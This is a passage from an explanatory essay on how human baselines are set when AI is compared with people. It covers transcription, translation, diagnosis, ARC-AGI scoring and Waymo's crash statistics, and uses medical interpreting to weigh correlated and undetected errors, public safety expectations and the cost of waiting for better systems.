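| IBM's transcriber 2, before and after correction | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 3, before and after correction | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

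On Switchboard, IBM's system beat Microsoft's transcribers and IBM's own transcriber 1, but lost to the corrected work of IBM's other two transcribers. Saon and colleagues took the best corrected transcript, with an error rate of 5.1%, as human performance and concluded that their system had not reached parity. If they had averaged the three uncorrected transcripts, the human error rate would have been 5.7%, and their system would have beaten it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to justify a human figure that is neither the mean nor the same measure they use for the model. On CallHome, the choice of human figure makes no difference, because all three of IBM's transcribers beat both systems even before correction.

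Microsoft's baseline suits a company that wants to know whether software could replace its transcription vendor. IBM's is better for measuring how accurately careful people can transcribe a call. Neither baseline supports a claim about humans in general.

Different instructions may also explain part of the gap. IBM's transcribers learned the guidelines for transcribing the test recordings, which cover details such as half-finished words, while Microsoft's transcribed as they usually did. Saon and colleagues attribute the large difference on CallHome to their best transcriber leaving out far fewer words.

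The Switchboard test also gave the systems an advantage that the transcribers presumably lacked, since 36 of its 40 speakers appear in the standard training recordings. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that people also made the reference transcripts. When a transcriber and the reference disagree about a mumbled word, the disagreement counts as the transcriber's error, even if the reference is wrong.

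### Translating the news

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, made a similar claim for a Microsoft translation system. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. This is a much weaker standard than a non-inferiority test, especially if the judges miss subtle errors. The judges were bilingual crowd workers who scored single sentences in random order.

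Two other teams then gave the same translations to different judges. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions. Four judged which version better conveyed the Chinese original. They preferred the machine's version of single sentences 103 times and the human's 86 times, a difference chance could easily produce. But when judging whole articles, they preferred the human's version 104 times and the machine's 74 times.

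One article was about an app called "WeChat Move the Car". The human translator used that name throughout, but the machine translation system gave the app three different names. A judge who sees one sentence at a time can't notice the inconsistency.

The result for whole articles is less certain than it would be with 178 independent preferences, because the same four people judged the same 50 articles. But four other translators, who judged only how well the English read, also preferred the human versions of the articles, by 99 to 44.

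Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, also found a problem with the test material. Half of the "Chinese" sentences were originally English sentences that translators had put into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and so easier for a machine to translate. Toral and colleagues had two professional translators and three bilingual researchers without translation qualifications rank the versions, then converted the rankings into scores.

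| Texts and judges | Human translation | Microsoft's system | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First written in English, all judges | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| First written in Chinese, all judges | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| First written in Chinese, professionals | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |
| First written in Chinese, non-professionals | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |

Two professionals are a small sample, and they didn't agree much (kappa was 0.25, against 0.13 for the non-professionals). However, when Toral and colleagues reanalysed the crowd workers' original scores using only the texts first written in Chinese, the human translations scored significantly higher. The parity result therefore depended on the choice of texts even with Microsoft's own judges. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, later confirmed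 that the professional translations contained significantly fewer errors.

Machine translation has since improved so much that these objections no longer apply to the best systems. At the annual Conference on Machine Translation, annotators mark errors in both a human translation and the systems' output. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) report in *REBEAL* that the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. They also cite the conference's 2025 findings as evidence that language models can match or exceed human translation on standard tests.

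The human translations in these rankings also vary in quality. For English to German in 2024, the conference had two human translations of the same material, which ranked 6th and 9th of 19, so the two systems between them beat one human translation and lost to the other. For Chinese to English in 2023, the human translation ranked 12th of 16, and annotators found errors in 87% of its segments. Beating that translation is weak evidence of how a system would compare with a good translator.

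According to *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), leading systems have overtaken the human translation on accuracy, but the human translation is still clearly more fluent. On the paper's combined score for both qualities, the human translation and the two best systems are about equal. A hospital would probably care more about accuracy, as long as patients can understand the translation. But these rankings cover written text, mostly in widely used languages such as German, Spanish and Chinese, so they don't show how well an AI would interpret a conversation in Somali.

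### Diagnosing difficult cases

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with a few sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI then asks questions and orders tests, and another AI supplies the answers from the case file. A diagnosis counts as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the published one.

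The human baseline was 21 doctors from the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, average | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| Best doctor | 41% | – |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper version | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

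The study compared individual doctors working from memory with a simulated team. The doctors could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, although in ordinary practice they could look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. MAI-DxO uses one language model to simulate a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis. Its most accurate version combines several such panels.

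Nori and colleagues restricted the doctors because the cases are online, where a search could turn up the answer. Some search engines also show AI-generated summaries, and the researchers wanted to measure the doctors' own ability. These are good reasons to block the published cases and AI tools, but not to take away every reference. The researchers could have provided an offline medical library or let two doctors discuss each case.

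How much this would have helped is unclear. The doctors would have needed to quadruple their average score to catch up, which seems unlikely from textbooks alone. Specialists might have made a bigger difference, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that no single doctor could be expected to master all these cases. They ask whether AI should be compared with an individual physician or a hospital's whole team.

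The doctors also saw only the 56 newest of the 304 cases, while the AI scores in the table cover all of them. This didn't inflate the AI systems' lead, because they tended to do better on those 56.

The study supports the claim that MAI-DxO diagnoses rare, difficult cases more accurately than generalists working alone without references. It couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person, because every patient in the test was ill. A chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the result under the heading "AI crossed the expert baseline". Only the note beneath it mentions that the experts were generalists without search.

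### Revising a human baseline in 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation runs reasoning tests that are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. On its leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, it listed human performance as 100%. The LessWrong post *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated* points out that this meant at least two people had solved at least part of each puzzle, out of the nine or ten who usually tried it. It didn't mean that anyone had solved every puzzle. On the puzzles used to rank AI systems, the average participant solved about half.

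Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 85% on the same test. That is below human level if the baseline is what a panel of people can solve between them, but far above it if the baseline is the average participant. By the panel standard, ten interpreters could score 100% if at least two of them got each sentence right, even if none of them could interpret a whole visit without an error.

For the next test, ARC-AGI-3, the foundation changed the human baseline itself. Participants have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. An AI's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes:

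level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)²

The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC AGI 3 offers 2m to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replaces this baseline with the median player on each level, because a lucky early choice could make the original too strict.

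Suppose five people finish a level in 10, 12, 20, 26 and 40 actions, and an AI takes 24. Against the second-best player, the AI scores (12 ÷ 24)², or 25%. Against the median player, it scores (20 ÷ 24)², or 69%. In practice, the new baseline and a higher cap on level scores together raised overall scores by only about half a percentage point. One likely reason is that an AI scores zero on any level it doesn't finish, whichever player sets the baseline.

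The "median player" is also better than the name suggests. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* takes the median only of people who completed the level, and picks the slower of the middle two when their number is even. In one public game, just 2 of 14 players finished the last level. The slower of those two sets the baseline and is also the second-best player, so the change of rule made no difference there. Across the 25 public games, participants finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%), so if the median included everyone who tried, the median player would often be someone who didn't finish.

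### Whom to test, and how many

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Position*, a paper arguing for better ones. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between people and AI, and they provide a checklist for designing and reporting baselines. Kang and colleagues found no human baseline in about half of 101 reports on image tests. Another 28 gave a human score but not the number of participants, so at most 21 reported how many people took part.

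Researchers should first decide which population their sample is meant to represent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that a sample of all ages and health conditions would include babies and people with cognitive decline, which might make "human level" easier for AI to reach. Neither sample would work for judging an AI interpreter, because most people in either one couldn't do the job. A clinic needs to sample from the people who interpret there, or from those it could realistically hire.

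The number of people matters as well as the number of questions. SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning with over 200 questions, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine people. Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The site once cited this as evidence that people outperformed every model tested, but has since crossed that claim out. If individual scores typically vary by 10 percentage points (an assumed figure), the uncertainty in the average is

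standard error = 10 ÷ √9 = 3.3 points

With nine people, the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 91%, which easily includes the model's score. With 36 people, the interval would shrink to about 3.4 points on either side. Adding more questions would help much less, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between people.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, recommends in its guidance *Best Practice* that human baselines "should themselves be statistically robust". In an interpreting trial, researchers should therefore report each interpreter's error rate and calculate the confidence interval from the variation between interpreters.

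### Training, pay and tools

The people used as a baseline must have the level of skill that the claim refers to. IBM chose its transcribers for the quality of their past work, so they don't represent the average transcriber. Similarly, a hospital that tests an AI against its two best interpreters will learn whether the AI can beat its best staff, but not whether it can beat whoever is on duty.

Pay can change how people approach a test. Participants in the ARC-AGI-2 study earned a fee for attending plus $5 per puzzle solved, and had 90 minutes. Anyone who wanted to earn the most would skip the hard puzzles, according to the LessWrong post. Paying interpreters for each recording they finish would likewise encourage them to rush. An hourly rate better matches the way many of them work.

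People who know they are being tested may also try harder than usual. Microsoft avoided this by hiding the test in its vendor's weekly work. A hospital could ask its interpreters to agree in advance to occasional unannounced test calls.

Whether to allow tools depends on what the comparison is meant to show. Unlike the diagnosis study, *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build and improve AI agents, allowed them. Two people attempted each task, with about four hours to work and access to Anthropic's coding assistant. The AI agent did worse than the stronger person on most tasks. This baseline shows whether the agent adds anything for people who already have AI help, while a baseline without tools shows how the agent compares with unaided skill. If a clinic's interpreters normally use a glossary of drug names, testing them without it would make them look worse than they are at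 work.

### Giving both sides the same task

Even when people and AI get the same questions, small changes in presentation can have large effects on scores. Kang and colleagues first cut questions to two answer choices. When they restored the original choices, people's accuracy fell by 16 to 21 percentage points, partly because guesses were less likely to be right.

The published human score on V\*, a test of spotting small details in large images, is 98.95%. In the study by Kang and colleagues, people scored 60.6% on a sample of these questions, even with unlimited viewing time and only two answers to choose from. Some details may have been too small to see on a fixed-size screen. The researchers recommend letting people zoom in or labelling the score as limited by the display.

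Identical conditions aren't always fair, though. An interpreter who works from a recording can't ask the speaker to repeat or explain. Suppose 6 in every 100 utterances are unclear, and an interpreter makes 2 errors on the other 94. The figures are invented:

| | Recording | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| What the interpreter does with 6 unclear utterances | Guesses, and gets half wrong | Asks, which clears up 5, and guesses the last |
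| Errors on unclear utterances | 3 | 0.5 on average |
| Errors on clear utterances | 2 | 2 |
| Errors per 100 utterances | 5 | 2.5 |

An AI that makes 4 errors per 100 utterances would make fewer errors than this interpreter does on recordings, but more than the interpreter does in the clinic. If the AI can also ask for clarification, testing it on recordings could make it look worse too.

A better test would use actors as the doctor and patient, as Hale and colleagues did for police interviews. The actors could have a rewording ready for each difficult line and use it only if the interpreter or the AI asks. An app that can't ask should be tested as it is, because that is how patients would use it. The researchers should also count and time the requests, since an interpreter who queries every sentence could make very few errors but leave the doctor no time to examine the patient.

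If only recordings are available, each side could be allowed to replay an utterance once. This would help with a mumbled word but not with an ambiguous one, which the speaker would need to explain. IBM's transcribers could replay a call several times, so their error rate would be the wrong baseline for an interpreter who hears a sentence once and must respond immediately.

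## Holding AI to a superhuman standard

An AI interpreter that only matches well-trained professionals fails the superhuman standard. This can seem unfair, because if the AI and a professional each make two consequential errors per visit, their patients seem equally safe. Supporters of the standard reply that equal error rates can still cause unequal harm, because the same AI fault may affect many patients and people may be less likely to catch it than a professional's error.

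### When one fault reaches many patients

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 interpreted visits a month, and each has a 1% chance of containing a dangerous error. The hospital should expect 10 errors a month, whoever interprets. The monthly number could stay close to 10 or vary widely, and the standard deviation measures this spread.

If the hospital uses many interpreters who err independently, the standard deviation is

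√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 3.1

Most months will have between 4 and 16 errors, and a month with 20 or more will come about once in 25 years.

Now suppose a single AI handles every visit. In one month out of 100, a fault spoils all 1,000 visits, and in the other 99 the AI makes no errors. The expected number is still 10 a month, but the standard deviation is

1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 99.5

Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. An AI might get one drug name wrong every time, which affects only the patients who take that drug. If ρ is the correlation between errors in any two visits, the standard deviation for *n* visits with error chance *p* is

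√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

A correlation of only 0.01 raises it from 3.1 to 10.4, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 31.6.

The average harm is the same in all these cases, but a hospital can phone ten patients to correct a mistake much more easily than a thousand. Correlated errors also make repetition less useful. If a nurse goes over the instructions again through a second, independent interpreter, the chance that both get them wrong is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If both conversations go through the same faulty AI, the chance is 1 in 100. Testing is also less reliable, since a one-month trial of the all-or-nothing AI would most likely find no errors.

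A hospital that checks one company's AI with another's may still miss errors, because both models can make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of language models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Better models may therefore provide less protection against each other's mistakes.

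*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right on 99.6% of questions. Some of the 15 were presumably weak, which would also lower the vote's accuracy, but on 98.4% of questions at least one model had the right answer, and the vote was often still wrong.

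Models can also be confident in the errors they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave some of the same wrong answers to hard science questions, and consistently repeated them when asked again. The evidence is weak because it comes from 46 questions and the overlap was not statistically significant.

None of these tests involved interpreting, and random guessing doesn't show how people would answer. If a question has one tempting wrong answer, two people who get the question wrong will often both choose it. To show that AI errors are more correlated than human errors, researchers would need to give people the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues do cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

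Interpreters' mistakes aren't independent either. A clinic with only one Amharic interpreter exposes all its Amharic-speaking patients to that person's repeated mistakes, and graduates of the same course may have learned the same wrong term. But an AI's repeated mistakes could affect patients at every clinic that uses it, not just one.

The best reply to the argument from correlated errors is that a shared fault can be found once and fixed everywhere, so correlation is an advantage for the AI when detection is quick. Suppose staff notice the all-or-nothing fault after 50 visits and switch the AI off until the supplier has repaired it. The expected number of errors falls to 0.01 × 50, or 0.5 a month, compared with 10 for the interpreters, whose separate mistakes would have to be corrected one by one.

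Self-driving cars show both sides of this. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when many Waymo robotaxis froze and blocked major intersections. The same month, Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. A recall can correct a whole fleet, but updates can also introduce faults. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" on their safety records after a major update.

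### Mistakes that nobody notices

How much harm errors do also depends on how often somebody catches them in time:

expected harm = volume × error rate × severity × chance of going undetected

For interpreting, volume is the number of visits and the error rate is consequential errors per visit. Severity is the average harm that an uncaught error does, on any scale that is the same for both sides. Here is an invented example:

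| | Visits | Errors per visit | Severity | Chance of going undetected | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters | 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1,000 |
| AI, same error rate | 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 80% | 1,600 |
| AI, lower error rate | 1,000 | 1.25 | 1 | 80% | 1,000 |

This AI has to make 37.5% fewer errors than the interpreters to do the same amount of harm. The formula therefore gives a reason to demand more of an AI than an equal error rate, and can be used to calculate how much lower its error rate should be. If people caught the AI's errors more easily than the interpreters', the formula would justify a lower standard.

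A single average can mislead if the most severe errors are also the hardest to catch. Calculating the harm from each kind of error separately and adding up the results is safer. A cheap AI may also handle three times as many visits and so do three times as much harm in total, but whether that is bad depends on what care those patients would have had without it.

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, give reasons to expect people to miss more AI errors than human ones. Our safeguards evolved to deal with human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because people get worse at a task after doing it for too long, and hospital staff write on a patient's limb before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the correct one. People also tend to make mistakes in subjects they know little about, and often admit that they don't know. Schneier and Sanders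 describe language models' mistakes as scattered across subjects and stated with full confidence.

This is partly right for interpreting. An interpreter who doesn't know a word may hesitate or ask, while an app usually produces a fluent sentence whether or not it is correct. But in the trial by Feinberg and colleagues, Google Translate's errors clustered in Arabic, Burmese and Swahili, so a clinic could lower its risk a lot by using the app only for other languages. Schneier and Sanders's essay concludes with a similar recommendation, to limit AI to decisions that suit its actual abilities.

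People also miss human interpreters' errors, as the California clinicians' high ratings of ad hoc interpreters showed. The 50% in the table may therefore be too generous to people. Nobody seems to have measured how often doctors and patients catch an AI's errors and an interpreter's errors in the same conversations. Without that measurement, the formula can't determine how much better an AI has to be.

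Warning users may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people classified samples with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Afterward, 93% of those who had been warned reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. A warning would probably do less for a doctor who speaks no Vietnamese, because the doctor can't check the app's Vietnamese, whereas these participants could look at the samples themselves.

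Driving gives mixed evidence on whether unfamiliar errors are worse. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another car had knocked her under it. A human driver would probably have stopped. But Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) quotes an observation that Waymo's cars "have never run off the road into trees". An AI can make strange mistakes and still avoid some of the worst human ones, so the formula needs a separate term for severity.

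### Interpreters' errors in AI-written notes

AI can also affect whether anyone catches a human error. An AI scribe is software that listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial scribes on five scripts with 20 deliberate interpreting errors. Three Spanish-speaking medical students played the patient, clinician and interpreter, and the scribes wrote notes from the recordings in August 2025.

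| Errors carried into the note | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| In what the patient said | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| In what the clinician said | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Omissions | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Substitutions | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Additions | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| All errors | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

In one visit, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient had no black stools, although the patient had never heard that part of the question. Black stools can be a sign of internal bleeding, so a later doctor might wrongly rule out bleeding.

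The low figures for clinicians' speech are less reassuring than they look. One script reused the Tylenol mistake from the California recordings, in which the doctor said six hours and the interpreter said four. Both notes recorded six. Rabotin and colleagues counted this as an error that did not spread, which fits their definition, but the patient would still go home with the wrong instruction. Anyone who checked the note later would find it correct and have no reason to call the patient.

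The figures for patients' speech may look worse than they are, because the study had no human comparator. A doctor who speaks no Spanish would presumably have written down whatever the interpreter said, including any errors. Scribe A did better twice, when it recorded a child's wheezing and the yellow crust on a rash from the original Spanish after the interpreter had left them out. A scribe could be a useful check if it flagged such differences for the doctor instead of silently choosing one version.

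Twenty scripted errors are too few for reliable percentages. Three of the 23 cases across both scribes are also disputable, because the scribe recorded a denial the patient never made, which could be called the scribe's own invention. Without those three, the scribes' totals are 9 and 11 out of 20.

### How much better people want machines to be

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked a representative sample of 1,745 Americans how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would accept a car that avoided 10% of the average driver's accidents. Respondents also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. Those who rated their own driving more highly also wanted the car to be safer.

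Answers like these can be less irrational than they seem, because some very bad drivers raise the average accident rate. Suppose 10% of drivers cause 60% of accidents. The other 90% have 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 44%, of the average accident rate, and each of them could truthfully say that 56% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. But Shariff and colleagues ran a second survey that asked people what percentage of drivers they were safer than. No more than half of drivers can be in the top half on that scale, and people still placed themselves far too high.

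Dislike of machines explained less. Half the people in the first survey answered the same question about a human ride-hailing driver, and they too wanted someone much safer than average. People were significantly more willing to ride with the human than with the machine only when both avoided 75% or 90% of accidents.

*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews surveys and experiments on self-driving cars and also concludes that matching human safety is far from enough for most people to accept them. Pedestrians and cyclists, who have more to fear from human drivers, viewed the cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

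*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* describes an informal poll of 44 staff in a Danish radiology department. On average, they would accept errors in 11.3% of human reports on knee arthritis but only 6.8% of an AI's. The group included secretaries, and answers varied widely across the group. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* reports a survey of 3,086 people in Germany, which found that the public underestimates how many errors algorithms make and would accept even fewer than it estimates.

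Women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish study, were also much more willing to forgive a radiologist than an AI for missing a cancer. Most thought people naturally make mistakes but technology shouldn't. Two gave the better reason that an AI's error could be systematic and affect many women, while one radiologist might miss a few cases in a day.

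Patients with macular disease, which damages central vision, took a different view in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* (2026). They ranked ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. The error rate and a second check mattered most. Whether a human or an AI made the decision mattered little, and the patients had almost no preference about which did the checking. One possible explanation is that people demand extra safety from an AI partly because they don't know its error rate, and demand less once they know it.

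The public's demand is therefore partly reasonable and partly bias. Correlated and undetected errors justify a safety margin, though surveys can't establish how large it should be. People's tendency to overrate their own driving is not a reason for a margin. That bias also has no close equivalent in a patient who speaks no English, because the patient has no interpreting skill to overrate, although a doctor with some school Spanish might overrate theirs.

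Accountability is another reason for caution. A hospital can retrain or dismiss an interpreter, but an AI's error may leave the clinic and the supplier blaming each other. Companies do sometimes pay for their machines' mistakes. After the dragging incident, Cruise paid the pedestrian about $10 million and California regulators fined the company, which General Motors later closed. A mistranslated dose is much harder to notice than a crash, so a clinic that wants this kind of accountability would need to keep recordings, which an app can make automatically.

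### The cost of waiting

A superhuman standard also does harm if it keeps a better system out of use. Suppose interpreters at a large hospital make 2 consequential errors per visit and an AI makes 1.8, and the errors are equally severe and equally likely to be caught. If the hospital has 10,000 interpreted visits a year and waits for a better AI, 2,000 more errors will occur each year it waits.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research institute, studied this trade-off for self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes their model, which estimates US road deaths under 500 scenarios. It combines how quickly people adopt the cars, how quickly the cars improve, and how much people drive. The article compares two of these scenarios:

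| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction, compared with average drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in most of them it also saved more in the near term.

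Cars that are only 10% safer save few of those lives. In the early scenario, the cars are about 90% safer by 2035, when they still drive a minority of miles. Most of the gain comes from having very safe cars in wide use sooner. The result therefore depends on the assumptions that cars improve by driving on public roads and that a country that waits falls behind.

Kalra herself doubted that the lowest bar was best. A crash could cause a backlash that stops the industry, so she thought the right bar was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a self-driving car company, and said that he and the company had no influence on the study.

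The assumption about learning holds less well for interpreting. AI interpreters can improve as general language models do, whether or not a particular clinic uses them. A clinic's own visits would help improve the AI mainly if the clinic recorded them, had someone mark the errors and sent the results to the supplier, which raises privacy problems. The harm from waiting for a better AI interpreter therefore comes mostly from today's errors and less from lost learning.

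### Waymo's human baseline

Waymo's record shows how well a system can perform on limited routes before it goes into general use. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to Waymo, they had 82% fewer crashes involving an injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

Waymo calculates the human baseline in steps:

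1. It takes crashes that police recorded in the counties where it operates, and divides the number of vehicles in those crashes by the miles people drove there. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
2. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since crash rates are usually higher in dense areas.
3. It raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that nobody reports to the police.

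The result is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for Waymo. If the third step divides the reported rate by 0.68, as such corrections usually do, the uncorrected human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower. The correction is reasonable but comes from a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities.

The unit in the first step also matters. Per million miles driven, the US has 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 vehicles involved in them, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's rate counts each Waymo vehicle in a crash, so comparing it with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make Waymo look about 1.7 times as bad as it should.

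The human baseline varies more between cities than Waymo's rate does. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo has 0.56 and 0.67. Waymo's rate is 71% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 90% lower in San Francisco. The reduction is larger in San Francisco mostly because the human baseline is higher there.

How much safer an AI appears than a human also depends on which errors are counted. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's statement that its cars are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". That fits crashes with serious injuries, of which Waymo now reports 95% fewer, or one twentieth as many. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes of any kind, which makes its cars between five and six times safer by that measure.

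Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026) examined Waymo's record for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), using reports from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

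The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own, but the pattern across cities differs. Among the three cities with the most driving, Waymo reports its largest advantage over people in San Francisco, yet IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes there. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighting towards busy streets may also raise its human baseline in that city. IIHS could not make the same comparison for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

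Henry Liu of the University of Michigan raised two further objections in Zipper's article, published six months before the IIHS study. He said that he had seen no unbiased analysis and that Waymo had driven mostly on slow urban streets. The IIHS study partly answers the first objection, though it relied on Waymo for the mileage. Leaving freeways out of the human baseline makes the comparison fairer, but the result doesn't apply to freeways.

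Koopman pointed out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. This probably makes the overall injury figure look better than it should, but it can't explain why Waymo had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, since an empty car can hit a pedestrian as easily as an occupied one.

Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, looked at deaths instead. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Americans drive about 80 million miles per death, so at the human rate one would expect about 1.6 deaths over Waymo's distance. Two or more would occur by chance nearly half the time, so the figure doesn't show whether Waymo is more or less dangerous than human drivers. Koopman estimated that a clear answer would take about 2 billion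 miles.

An average driver is also a low bar for a superhuman standard. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out that the average includes people who are drunk, texting or still learning to drive. Fitzgerald (2026) argues for comparing robotaxis with public transport instead, citing an estimate that drivers die at 10 times the rate of transit riders. Waymo hasn't published a crash rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive, and it has found no public data on taxi drivers that would support a comparison.

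Waymo has used a stricter baseline in simulations. Waymo (2022) modelled a driver who is never impaired and always watches the hazard, and who "simply does not exist in the human population". Engineers placed this driver in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. According to The Robot Report, the modelled driver prevented 62% of the crashes and cut the risk of serious injury by 84%, and Waymo's system did better still. This standard is superhuman in the strict sense, but the test covers only crashes that a person had already caused or failed to avoid, so it can't show how often the system would create a new kind of crash.

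### If the bar were the best-trained interpreters

The strictest human baseline with published figures for an AI interpreter is a professional with at least 100 hours of training. These interpreters made about 0.2 consequential errors per visit, but that rate may come from a single error in about four visits, in which case the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.006 to 1.4 per visit. An AI that made one consequential error every two visits could therefore be far worse than these interpreters or nearly three times as good.

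Someone would have to measure the interpreters again before holding an AI to their level. They would also have to decide what "clearly better" means. If interpreters make *h* consequential errors per visit and the AI makes *a*, the number of visits needed on each side is roughly

n = 6.2 × (h + a) ÷ (h − a)²

This gives an 80% chance of confirming that the AI is better, with a one-sided 5% test and errors that occur independently.

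| Interpreters' errors per visit | AI's errors per visit | Visits needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | about 50 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | about 190 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | about 5,900 |

A large hospital network could run a study of 190 visits in Spanish, which would be big for this field. The study would need fewer visits if the AI and the interpreters worked on the same conversations, but more if errors cluster within visits. For Burmese or Somali, the network might not find enough highly trained interpreters to set a baseline.

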